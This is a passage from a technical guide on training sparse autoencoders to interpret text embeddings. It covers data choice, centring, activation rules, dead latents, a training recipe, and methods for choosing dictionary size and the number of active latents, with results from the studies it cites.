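The training data should also match the dictionary's later use. A dictionary meant to explain a search engine that stores one embedding per web page should be trained on pages. One learned from sentences may have no latent for a property that shows only across a whole page, such as being a product comparison. The training data should also include search queries, since they are much shorter than documents and have a different form. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained on 8.8 million passages and 0.5 million queries from a standard search dataset. Bouchacourt and Brison had only 1,400 training queries for 244,600 medical texts, so they averaged the reconstruction error separately over queries and documents, then added the two averages to give both groups equal total weight.

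An early experiment with sentence embeddings, from the winter of 2023–24, used far more texts than the first work on abstracts. Its author split a general collection of English text into about 31 million sentences and trained SAEs with the L1 penalty, the term $\lambda\|f\|_1$ in the loss given earlier. The dictionaries were 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as large as the embedding, and only the 8-times ones gave good results. The larger ones probably needed other settings, which the author had no time to explore, so 8 may not be the best factor. The table compares this set-up with those of Park and colleagues and of O'Neill and colleagues, who trained a separate SAE on each of their two sets of abstracts.

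| | Sentence experiment | O'Neill and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | About 31 million sentences | 272,000 astronomy and 153,000 computer science abstracts | 8.8 million passages, 0.5 million queries |
| Numbers per embedding | 512 to 2,048 | 1,536 | 768 |
| Control of sparsity | L1 penalty | $k$ largest, with $k$ from 16 to 128 | $k$ largest on average over a batch, with $k$ from 32 to 128 |
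| Dictionary size relative to embedding | 8 to 64 times | 2 to 9 times | 32 times |
| Training | 2 passes over the data | About 13,200 steps | 100 passes over the data |

The number of embeddings needed depends mainly on how rare the features of interest are. A feature present in one text out of 100,000 would occur about 310 times among 31 million sentences, but only once or twice among 153,000 abstracts, which is too few to learn a direction from. A useful check is the average number of times a latent fires per pass through the data, which is $Nk/m$ for $N$ embeddings when $k$ of the $m$ latents are active for each embedding. This is about 1,400 for O'Neill and colleagues' smallest astronomy setting and about 12,000 for Park and colleagues' sparsest one. These averages overstate how many examples rare latents get, since those fire much less often.

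Repeating the data does not add rare features. In the sentence experiment, training had to continue well after the loss had levelled off, but the write-up recommends collecting more text instead of making a second pass.

### Centring and scaling

The average of a model's embeddings is usually not zero. Write $\mu$ for this average and $w$ for the encoder weights of one latent. Before any offset, the latent receives

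$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second term depends on the text. If the first term is large and negative, the latent is dead, meaning it is never positive for any input. Its weights then receive no gradient, so training cannot improve them directly.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measures this problem with the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random initial weights and 100,000 inputs, the paper derives that the share of latents that are never positive is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 33% at $\gamma = 10$. Many more latents die when only the $k$ largest activations are kept, because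 the latents that point along $\mu$ are among the $k$ largest on every input. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, a similar formula gives a dead share of 94% at $\gamma = 5$.

These formulas agreed well with synthetic data. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, $\gamma$ also predicted which ones would have the most dead latents at the start. The tests used internal activations of language, image, protein and genome models, not text embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, however, $\gamma$ is easy to work out. The average cosine similarity $c$ between two randomly chosen texts equals $\|\mu\|^2$, and the total variance is $1 - c$, so

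$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

Even a high average similarity of 0.7 gives a $\gamma$ of only 1.5, at which about 0.3% of latents would never be positive. A $\gamma$ of 10 would require an average similarity of 0.99 between random texts. This problem should therefore be much milder in text embeddings than in the protein models that Simon and colleagues studied. Centring is still worthwhile because it takes almost no compute and a shared offset also distorts the selection of the $k$ active latents.

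The usual way to centre the embeddings is to initialise the decoder offset $b_d$ at their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Bouchacourt and Brison do this, as do Simon and colleagues. The encoder subtracts $b_d$ from its input, so at the start of training this has the same effect as subtracting the median beforehand.

O'Neill and colleagues normalised their embeddings to zero mean and unit variance. Scaling each coordinate separately gives coordinates with a small spread as much weight in the reconstruction error as those with a large spread. It also changes the angles between embeddings, which the search system relies on. Multiplying all coordinates by one common factor avoids both effects. Under an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ then has to be multiplied by the same factor, because doubling the length of every embedding quadruples the squared error but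 only doubles the penalty.

A stronger treatment, whitening, rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Simon and colleagues needed it when nearly all the variance lay in very few directions, as in a genome model where 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. They suggest whitening when the effective number of directions is below about 2% of the dimension, or about 20 for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Otherwise whitening is wasteful, because it makes the SAE use capacity on directions in which the embeddings hardly vary.

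### Fixed vocabularies and classical dictionary learning

SpLiCE, a method for the image and text model CLIP, uses a fixed dictionary of word embeddings instead of learning one. CLIP puts images and captions in one space, so the embedding of a word can serve as an atom that already has a name. For each image, SpLiCE uses sparse regression to rebuild the image's embedding from a few word embeddings with non-negative weights. This assumes that the vocabulary covers whatever the image embedding represents. A property with no word of its own is lost or appears as a mixture of other words. Images and texts also occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so image and text embeddings need to be centred separately.

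Classical dictionary learning finds the atoms as well, by alternating between two steps. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for the best sparse code for each embedding. With the codes fixed, it adjusts the dictionary to lower the reconstruction error. A common method for the first step, FISTA, repeats an update of the form

$$f \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; f + \eta\, W_d^\top (x - b_d - W_d f) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

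and adds momentum for speed. The update compares the remaining error with every atom, raises the activations of atoms that would reduce it, and then subtracts a small constant from all of them. In this way an atom that already explains part of the embedding removes that part before the other atoms respond to it. The method assumes that the code with the lowest loss is the right one, which the example of two explanations for one embedding showed can be false.

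The penalty lowers activations, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose an input has one feature of strength $a$ and the dictionary has the correct atom. The loss from the first section is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, a strength of 0.25 becomes 0.05, and anything below 0.2 becomes 0. Weak features therefore lose the largest share of their strength, and embeddings of long documents have many weak features.

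*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by using the penalty only to choose which atoms are active, then refitting their strengths without the penalty to minimise the reconstruction error. It also penalises pairs of very similar atoms that are active on the same input, because otherwise several atoms can converge on one direction.

### Activation rules in sparse autoencoders

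Types of SAE differ mainly in how they select which latents stay active. Common methods are ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK.

| Rule | Latents that stay active | What it assumes about the data | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those with a positive value after the offset | A fixed level separates presence from absence | Shrinks all strengths and removes weak features |
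| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold, with their full value | The same, but with a separate gap between zero and the lowest active value | The jump has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation |
| TopK | The $k$ largest on each input | Every input has about the same number of features | Adds false latents on simple inputs and drops true ones on complex inputs |
| BatchTopK | The $nk$ largest in a batch of $n$ inputs | Activations on different inputs are comparable | The code of an input depends on the rest of its batch during training |

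An example with $k = 2$ and two texts shows how the last two rules differ. The largest activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on a short text and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a long one. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.2 for the short text and 0.8 and 0.7 for the long one. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the short text gets one latent and the long text gets three. BatchTopK therefore suits collections that mix short queries with long passages. After training, the model may have to process texts without a batch, so Park and colleagues replace the rule with one threshold for all latents, the average of the $k$-th largest activation over the dataset. An input with unusually small activations may then get very few latents.

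The evidence does not favour one rule in all cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues report in their survey that BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK but had mixed results against JumpReLU on a language model. They also mention Gated SAEs, which avoid shrinkage by choosing the active latents and setting their strengths in separate calculations. Most work on text embeddings has used TopK or BatchTopK, probably because setting $k$ directly is simpler than finding a suitable $\lambda$.

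### What each encoder can detect

The choice of rule affects both the number of active latents and the region of the embedding space in which each latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes encoders as projections. The encoder computes a list of values $v = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e$ and returns the closest list in an allowed set, which determines those regions. For ReLU, the allowed set contains all lists without negative entries. TopK also limits the lists to at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a yes-or-no decision for each latent.

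With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active for exactly those embeddings that lie on one side of a flat boundary. These functions therefore suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. If informal, neutral and formal texts lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no latent can represent "neutral" alone.

Normalising embeddings to length 1 removes this difficulty. The embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere, so the three groups cannot be on a straight line, and a flat boundary can cut off a small cap around any one of them. The same is true of any tight group of similar texts, but a concept that occupies two distant regions may still need two latents.

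Under TopK, a latent is active when its value is among the $k$ largest. If the offsets are zero, doubling the length of an embedding doubles all the values and leaves the same latents active, so each latent is active in wedge-shaped regions that depend only on angle. This suits embeddings that a search system compares by cosine. But fixing $k$ also means assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

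Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents responded poorly to a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In 128 dimensions, TopK had high reconstruction errors on clusters that spanned more than $k$ dimensions. The same weaknesses appeared with a small language model trained on formal languages and with the image model DINOv2, but the team did not test text embeddings.

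Their alternative, SpaDE, assigns each latent a point in the embedding space, called a prototype, and calculates the latent's score from the squared distance to that point. It then subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the number chosen so that the resulting activations add up to 1. With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 on the line above, a neutral text at 2 has scores of −1, 0 and −1, which become activations of 0, 1 and 0. A formal text at 3 has scores of −4, −1 and 0, which become 0, 0 and 1. The middle latent is now active only for neutral texts. However, the activations are harder to read as the strengths of independent features because they are shares of a fixed total.

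*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are not enough to choose an SAE. Two types of SAE can do equally well on such a plot but find different concepts.

### Why one encoder pass can miss the best code

An SAE computes a sparse code in a single encoder pass, which is faster but less exact than searching for the best code for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, meaning that most of the computation needed to find codes happens during training. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code for the same dictionary.

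The earlier example with the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$ shows where the gap comes from. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, the strength of feature 2 is the smaller of the two coordinates divided by 0.71, which is 1.13 for both (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). But a latent in an SAE computes a single weighted sum of the coordinates. The sum $x_2/0.71$ is correct for the first embedding but gives 1.41 for the second, while $x_1/0.71$ is correct for the second but gives 1.41 for the first. No choice of weights works for both kinds of input.

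This is because feature 1 must not change latent 2's value when features 1 and 2 occur together, so latent 2's weights must be perpendicular to $d_1$. They must also be perpendicular to $d_3$, and in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. Latent 1's weights need to be perpendicular only to $d_2$, and $(1, -1)$ satisfies this. These weights give a negative value when feature 3 is present, which the ReLU sets to zero. Rare co-occurrence thus helps a simple encoder as well as making codes unique, because a latent's weights must be perpendicular only to the directions of features that occur together with its own.

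O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version. They assume more features than dimensions, inputs with up to $K$ features, where $K \geq 2$, and a dictionary with the restricted isometry property. Under these conditions, a linear map followed by a simple activation rule cannot recover every code, even though sparse coding can. The theorem does not give the size of the error on typical inputs.

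Choi and colleagues measured it on synthetic vectors of 768 numbers, each made from about 60 randomly chosen features. They trained SAEs, then kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoder's codes with codes from FISTA. In the table, "dictionary match" is the average cosine similarity between matched true and learned atoms. The last two columns show the correlation between true and recovered strengths.

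| SAE | Atoms | Dictionary match | Encoder's codes | FISTA codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Better codes removed most of the error when the dictionary was good, but made no difference when it was bad. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also reports that replacing an SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary frozen did not match learning the dictionary with FISTA from the start. A plausible explanation is that wrong codes during training push the atoms in wrong directions, which a better search afterwards can't repair.

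For this reason Choi and colleagues use FISTA throughout training. On their synthetic data, the method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and very uneven feature frequencies. On activations from language and image models, where the true features are unknown, separate runs agreed 17.6% more on dictionaries and 35.9% more on codes than the average for six kinds of SAE. However, the synthetic features occurred independently of one another, so the method may not recover features as well from real documents, whose topics are related.

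*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* connects the gap to faults in the dictionary. Making codes sparser usually increased the number of dead latents. It also worsened feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace a broad one, and absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already represents its content. Methods that relied less on a shared encoder had clearly fewer of these problems. The paper proposes a compromise that groups latents with similar directions, which takes less computation than a separate search for every input.

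In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a search that adds one atom at a time was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder of an ordinary SAE. This slowdown is a serious obstacle for the billions of activations in language-model research. It matters less for a few hundred thousand embeddings, particularly if the search runs only once, after training.

Two options take less computation. The first is a larger encoder. One extra layer is enough to compute the rule for feature 2 above, because the smaller of two numbers is $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt compared an ordinary SAE with one that had an extra encoder layer, on activations from the language model GPT-2. The larger encoder had a lower reconstruction error (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36). A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which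 texts would activate the latent. The median score of these predictions was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary one. But 22% of the larger encoder's latents were dead, twice as many as in the ordinary SAE, and none of the studies discussed here repeated the comparison on text embeddings.

The second option is to keep the encoder's support and refit only the strengths, which helps only if the support is right. In the made-up example from the first section, the encoder gave activations of 2.5 and 2.5, instead of 1 and 1, to the text about cooking and computer memory. It had chosen the right latents, so a least-squares fit on those two atoms returns exactly 1 and 1.

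### Dead latents and how to revive them

A latent can die because its value is never positive or, under TopK, never among the $k$ largest. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can kill latents during training, as can an uncentred mean. In the sentence experiment, a high $\lambda$ killed many latents early on, and raising $\lambda$ gradually from zero over the first quarter of training prevented this. *PUMA* (2026), a method for making text and image embeddings sparse for search, similarly changes $k$ in stages.

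The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss. It takes the error left by the active latents, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and asks the dead latents to reconstruct it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}} = \|e - W_d z\|_2^2$$

Here $z$ contains only the largest activations among the dead latents, so the loss gives those latents a gradient towards whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed. O'Neill and colleagues used $2k$ dead latents at a time and added 1/32 of this loss to the main loss. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired during one full pass over the data. Park and colleagues used a weight of 1/16 and counted a latent as dead after only 20 steps without firing, or about 82,000 embeddings. If a feature appears less than once in that many embeddings, its latent will often be counted as dead even if it works properly. An older remedy, resampling, gives dead latents new weights that point towards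 inputs that the model reconstructs poorly.

The auxiliary loss normally applies a ReLU before choosing the dead latents, so latents with negative values get no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues found that these latents recover only as $b_d$ slowly moves towards the mean. After 2 million steps, $b_d$ had covered about 90% of the distance at $\gamma = 20$, but only 50% to 70% at 30 or more. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after training without any remedy, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary of 8,192.

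Dead latents seem to be a smaller problem for text embeddings. O'Neill and colleagues trained their SAEs on centred data with an auxiliary loss, and none of the SAEs had dead latents at the end of training.

### Signs of a good run

The first number to check is the normalised error, which is the mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average embedding. A value of 0.2 means that the SAE accounts for 80% of the variance. Park and colleagues got 0.19 with 32 active latents and 0.11 with 128. With two other embedding models, they got 0.21 and 0.20 for 32 latents, so about 0.2 is a reasonable expectation for a working SAE with 32 active latents. Researchers should calculate the error on embeddings outside the training data, especially after many passes over a small collection.

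In the sentence experiment, the most reliable sign of a good run, apart from the error and the sparsity, was a histogram of the latents' log densities. In a good run it has two peaks. The left peak contains dead and extremely rare latents, which seldom had a clear meaning. Most of the readable latents were in the right peak, which contains latents that fire rarely but regularly. If the right peak is missing, the sparsity setting or the learning rate is probably wrong.

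Training a second SAE from a different random start also helps check whether the latents match the true features. On synthetic data, Choi and colleagues found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true features at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Low agreement is therefore a strong warning of poor recovery, though high agreement alone does not prove that the latents match the true features.

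### A worked recipe for embeddings of 1,024 numbers

The following recipe uses TopK with 8,192 latents, of which 32 are active. Both numbers are only starting values. The learning rate and the weight of the auxiliary loss come from O'Neill and colleagues.

1. Embed 2 million short passages and queries. The result is a matrix of 2,000,000 × 1,024 numbers, which takes 8.2 GB at 32 bits per number. Set aside 100,000 rows for testing.
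2. Subtract the geometric median of the training rows from every row. Then multiply everything by one constant, so that the average squared length is 1,024. Save the median and the constant, because converting reconstructions back into ordinary embeddings requires both.
3. Create the decoder matrix $W_d$ (1,024 × 8,192) with random columns of length 1, and the encoder matrix $W_e$ (8,192 × 1,024) as its transpose. Add the offsets $b_e$ (8,192 numbers) and $b_d$ (1,024 numbers), both starting at zero. The model has 16.8 million parameters.
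4. Take a batch of 4,096 × 1,024 numbers. The encoder turns it into 4,096 × 8,192 values. Keep the 32 largest in each row and set any negative ones to zero, which leaves at most 131,072 nonzero activations. The decoder returns a batch of 4,096 × 1,024.
5. Calculate the squared error and add 1/32 of the auxiliary loss, using up to 64 latents that have not fired during the last full pass. Update the parameters with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001, and rescale the columns of $W_d$ to length 1.
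6. Repeat this for 50 passes, or about 23,200 steps. Park and colleagues needed about 350 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a dictionary three times as large and about ten times as many training examples. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of calculation, this run would take roughly a quarter of an hour.
7. On the test rows, calculate the normalised error and plot the densities. The average density is 32/8,192, or about 0.4%, so the average latent fires about 7,400 times per pass over the training data.
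8. Train again from a different random start and compare the two dictionaries. The cosine similarities between their atoms form a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192. Match the atoms one to one and look at how many pairs are nearly identical.
9. For each embedding, refit the strengths of its 32 active latents by least squares, without allowing negative values. Store only the number and strength of each active latent. At two bytes for the number and four for the strength, a code takes 192 bytes, compared with 4,096 for the original embedding.

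## Choosing the dictionary size and the number of active latents

The recipe used 8,192 latents, of which 32 are active. This choice assumes that the embedding model represents roughly 8,000 features and that a typical text has roughly 32 of them. Researchers rarely know either number in advance. They also can't find the right values by trying several and keeping those with the lowest reconstruction error, because the error usually falls when either number rises, whether or not the latents get closer to the true features.

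### How error scales on text embeddings

O'Neill and colleagues measured this on their embeddings of scientific abstracts. They trained dictionaries of five sizes, each with $k$ set to 16, 32, 64 and 128. For a fixed $k$, the normalised error followed a power law in the number of latents $M$,

$$L(M) = c\,M^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers the error by only 8% to 12%. Halving the error would take a dictionary roughly 50 to 320 times as large, if the law held that far beyond the fourfold range of sizes they tested. The table gives some of their errors for the astronomy abstracts.

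| Active latents ($k$) | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.226 | 0.213 | 0.196 |
| 32 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| 64 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| 128 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.094 |

Doubling $k$ has a larger effect, lowering the error by about a fifth each time. But the table doesn't show which value of $k$ is correct. The error follows a power law, which has no bend at the true number of features, and it is still falling at $k = 128$. The extra latents are weak. With a dictionary of 3,072 latents, the mean strength of an active latent fell from 0.126 at $k = 16$ to 0.048 at $k = 128$. We can't tell from the reconstruction error whether the extra latents represent real but minor features of the abstracts or just correct small errors left by the other latents.

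### Better reconstruction with worse features

Synthetic data with known features can show whether a lower error means better latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* used a small network, of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied, that compresses 32 feature strengths to eight numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is absent with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the squared error of feature $i$ by $0.9^i$, so errors on later features count less. The trained network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22 well.

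SAEs with 128 atoms were then trained on the eight-dimensional vectors to compare the L1 penalty with TopK, using three random starts per setting. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and at least one atom was 0.90 or higher.

| Method | Setting | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $\lambda = 0.003$ | 14.7 | 0.00309 | 15% |
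| L1 | $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.7 | 0.00334 | 23% |
| L1 | $\lambda = 0.03$ | 7.9 | 0.00515 | 27% |
| L1 | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.01427 | 77% |
| TopK | $k = 13$ | 12.9 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| TopK | $k = 9$ | 9.0 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| TopK | $k = 6$ | 6.0 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| TopK | $k = 4$ | 4.0 | 0.01064 | 100% |

TopK with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 features in every run. With $k = 13$ the error was about one thirtieth as large, but only 11% of the features were recovered. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore select the worst dictionary in the table. In the L1 results, recovery was also highest where the error was highest.

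Random atoms would match about as many features as the SAE with $k = 13$ does. In eight dimensions, a random direction has about a 0.09% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.90 with a given feature, ignoring the sign, so 128 random atoms would match about 11% of the features. The SAE probably does no better because, with this many active latents, it can reconstruct its input without the right atoms. With 128 directions to choose from, eight positive strengths are enough to reproduce practically any vector of eight numbers.

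This makes $k = 13$ an extreme case. An embedding of 1,024 numbers with 32 active latents is far from the point where any set of atoms could reconstruct the input, although the drop to 53% at $k = 6$ shows that the problem starts earlier. The result for $k = 13$ varies between runs, since a later rerun from a single random start recovered 18 of the 22 features. The inputs had only 1.6 features on average and the experiment tried no $k$ below 4, so it shows only what happens when $k$ is too high. Recovery here measures only the direction of the atoms, and a matched atom may still fail to fire for its feature, as two of the 22 did in the rerun at $k = 4$.

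An experiment by Chen and colleagues on synthetic data with 128 features gave a similar result. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$, again with a threshold of 0.90. Chen and colleagues found that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as that feature occurs. This may explain the drop, since raising $k$ makes the average latent fire more often than the features occur.

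One training method sets target frequencies for groups of latents instead of fixing $k$. It recovered all the features when the targets covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they did not. The user still has to make an assumption about the data, but covering a wide range of frequencies is probably easier than guessing the correct $k$.

Every setting in a sweep can also be bad. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on synthetic vectors of 64 numbers, each containing about four to eight of 256 features on average. Some features occurred only when another feature was present. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every setting, but no SAE recovered all the features. The codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Counting even tiny activations, at least 75 latents were active on average,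 which is again more than the number of dimensions.

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a matching atom from 0.1% to 3.6%. None of the five penalties tested at 256 latents raised that share above 0.5%.

### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that choosing the smallest $k$ that gives a tolerable error is also a mistake, although the results above might suggest it. The paper's simplest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so an input had two features on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly.

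Another SAE started at the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four other features each took on part of the shared companion's direction. Those latents took on a negative part of it when the correlation was negative, and stayed correct when there was no correlation.

A small example, adapted from a proof in the same paper, shows why training does this. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 whenever it is present. Feature 1 appears alone in 10% of inputs, feature 2 appears alone in another 10%, and both appear together in a further 10%. The SAE can activate only one latent per input, and that latent's strength is the inner product of its atom and the input.

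| First atom | Squared error, feature 1 alone | Squared error, feature 2 alone | Squared error, both | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.85, 0.53), a mixture | 0.28 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The second atom is (0, 1) in both rows. The mixed atom gives a larger error when feature 1 appears alone, but this is outweighed by the smaller error when both features appear. Even a tiny rotation away from the true direction lowers the total error, because it reduces the error on inputs with both features in proportion to the angle and raises the error on inputs with feature 1 alone in proportion to the angle squared. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, so training can move away from the correct atoms even if it starts from them.

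Negative correlation matters for text because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Rare co-occurrence makes codes easier to identify when the dictionary is known, but it does not prevent latents from mixing features in this way when $k$ is too low.

A larger test had 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, and an average of 11 were present in each input. With 11 active latents, the SAE learned every feature. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent mixed several features together. The SAE with 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and also limited to 5. Using a plot of error against the number of active latents to choose between them would therefore lead to the wrong dictionary.

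In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, the SAE recovered better from starting with too many active latents than from starting with too few. When they lowered the number of active latents, $k$, from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong. If the right value is uncertain, starting with a high $k$ and reducing it gradually is therefore safer.

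The right $k$ also depends on the dictionary size, so a search over $k$ at one size does not give the right $k$ for another. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best $k$ was about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features an average input contained. Even with this $k$, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own, which is called hedging.

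### Ways to choose $k$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a statistic that needs no known features, the average overlap between pairs of atoms $w_i$ and $w_j$:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

If many latents contain parts of the same features, their atoms become more similar and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises. On synthetic data with 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. This roughly held when the features were represented in only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped.

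They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The statistic rose steeply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict known labels, also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs for language models have fewer than 100 active latents, so the paper concludes that their $k$ is probably too low.

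The value of 200 does not carry over to text embeddings, which these experiments did not test. The statistic could also be harder to interpret for text embeddings, since related features may overlap in direction even in a perfect dictionary. A steep rise at low $k$ would still be a useful warning. On one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could be used to rule out low values of $k$ but not to identify the best one.

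There may be no single best number of active latents. With 750 active, the Gemma SAE showed signs that the number was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, performed better than BatchTopK when many latents were active. On the synthetic data, its number of active latents also stayed close to the correct 11 over a wide range of penalties. Plotting the number of active latents against the penalty and looking for a flat stretch could therefore be an easy extra check.

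A second approach is to judge the latents by how well a language model can predict their activity from their labels. O'Neill and colleagues tested this on six new abstracts per latent. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. It was higher for smaller dictionaries and lower $k$, probably because broad latents are easier to label. Choosing the settings with the best label scores would therefore favour small dictionaries, even if they miss important distinctions. The scores are more useful for rejecting settings where many latents have no clear meaning.

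A third approach is to compare runs from different random starts. Chen and colleagues note that the features TopK learns can depend heavily on the start. But high agreement between runs does not show that $k$ is right, because if $k$ is too low, correlations in the data could produce the same mixtures in every run.

The table shows what each method requires for a dictionary of 8,192 latents. At the recipe's estimate of 15 minutes per run, training at eight values of $k$ with three random starts each would take about six hours.

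| Method | Cost | Where the studies discussed here tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | One training run per setting | Text embeddings |
| Label quality | About 57,000 language-model calls per setting, or 1,400 for a sample of 200 latents | Text embeddings |
| Agreement between runs | At least two training runs per setting | Synthetic data, language and image models |
| Overlap between atoms | One run per setting, then a quick comparison of 34 million pairs | Synthetic data, two language models |
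| Sparse probing | One run per setting and a set of labelled texts | Two language models |

Some methods try to choose the number of active latents for each input automatically. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe AdaptiveK, which predicts the number from the input, and Top-AFA, which adds latents until their squared activations add up to the squared length of the input. Top-AFA assumes that the atoms are nearly perpendicular, in which case the two quantities should match.

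This assumption is doubtful for embeddings with many related features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report that the method seems to activate far more latents than most researchers consider practical. Another proposal is to choose the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the data, but they note that this can only compare SAEs with almost equal reconstruction error. Changing $k$ at a fixed dictionary size changes the error, so the proposal cannot be used to choose $k$ in that case.

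For embeddings, it is reasonable to first sweep $k$ over a wide range and discard the low values where the overlap between atoms rises steeply. Label quality and agreement between runs can then help exclude values that are too high. Reconstruction error is still useful because an application may need a certain accuracy, but it should not be the only basis for choosing among the remaining settings.

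### Feature splitting and the question of a correct size

For synthetic data, the natural dictionary size is the number of features. It is less clear that such a number exists for real embeddings, partly because a larger dictionary may replace a broad latent with several narrow ones (feature splitting).

O'Neill and colleagues studied this by taking each latent in a larger dictionary and finding the most similar atom in a smaller one. They concentrated on three dictionaries for each subject, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents and $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64 respectively. The astronomy dictionaries contained three kinds of case:

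- **Recurring latents.** All three dictionaries had a single latent for O-type stars, with almost identical atoms.
- **Split latents.** All three had a general latent for periodicity, and the larger ones added narrower latents. The one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars appeared only in the largest dictionary.
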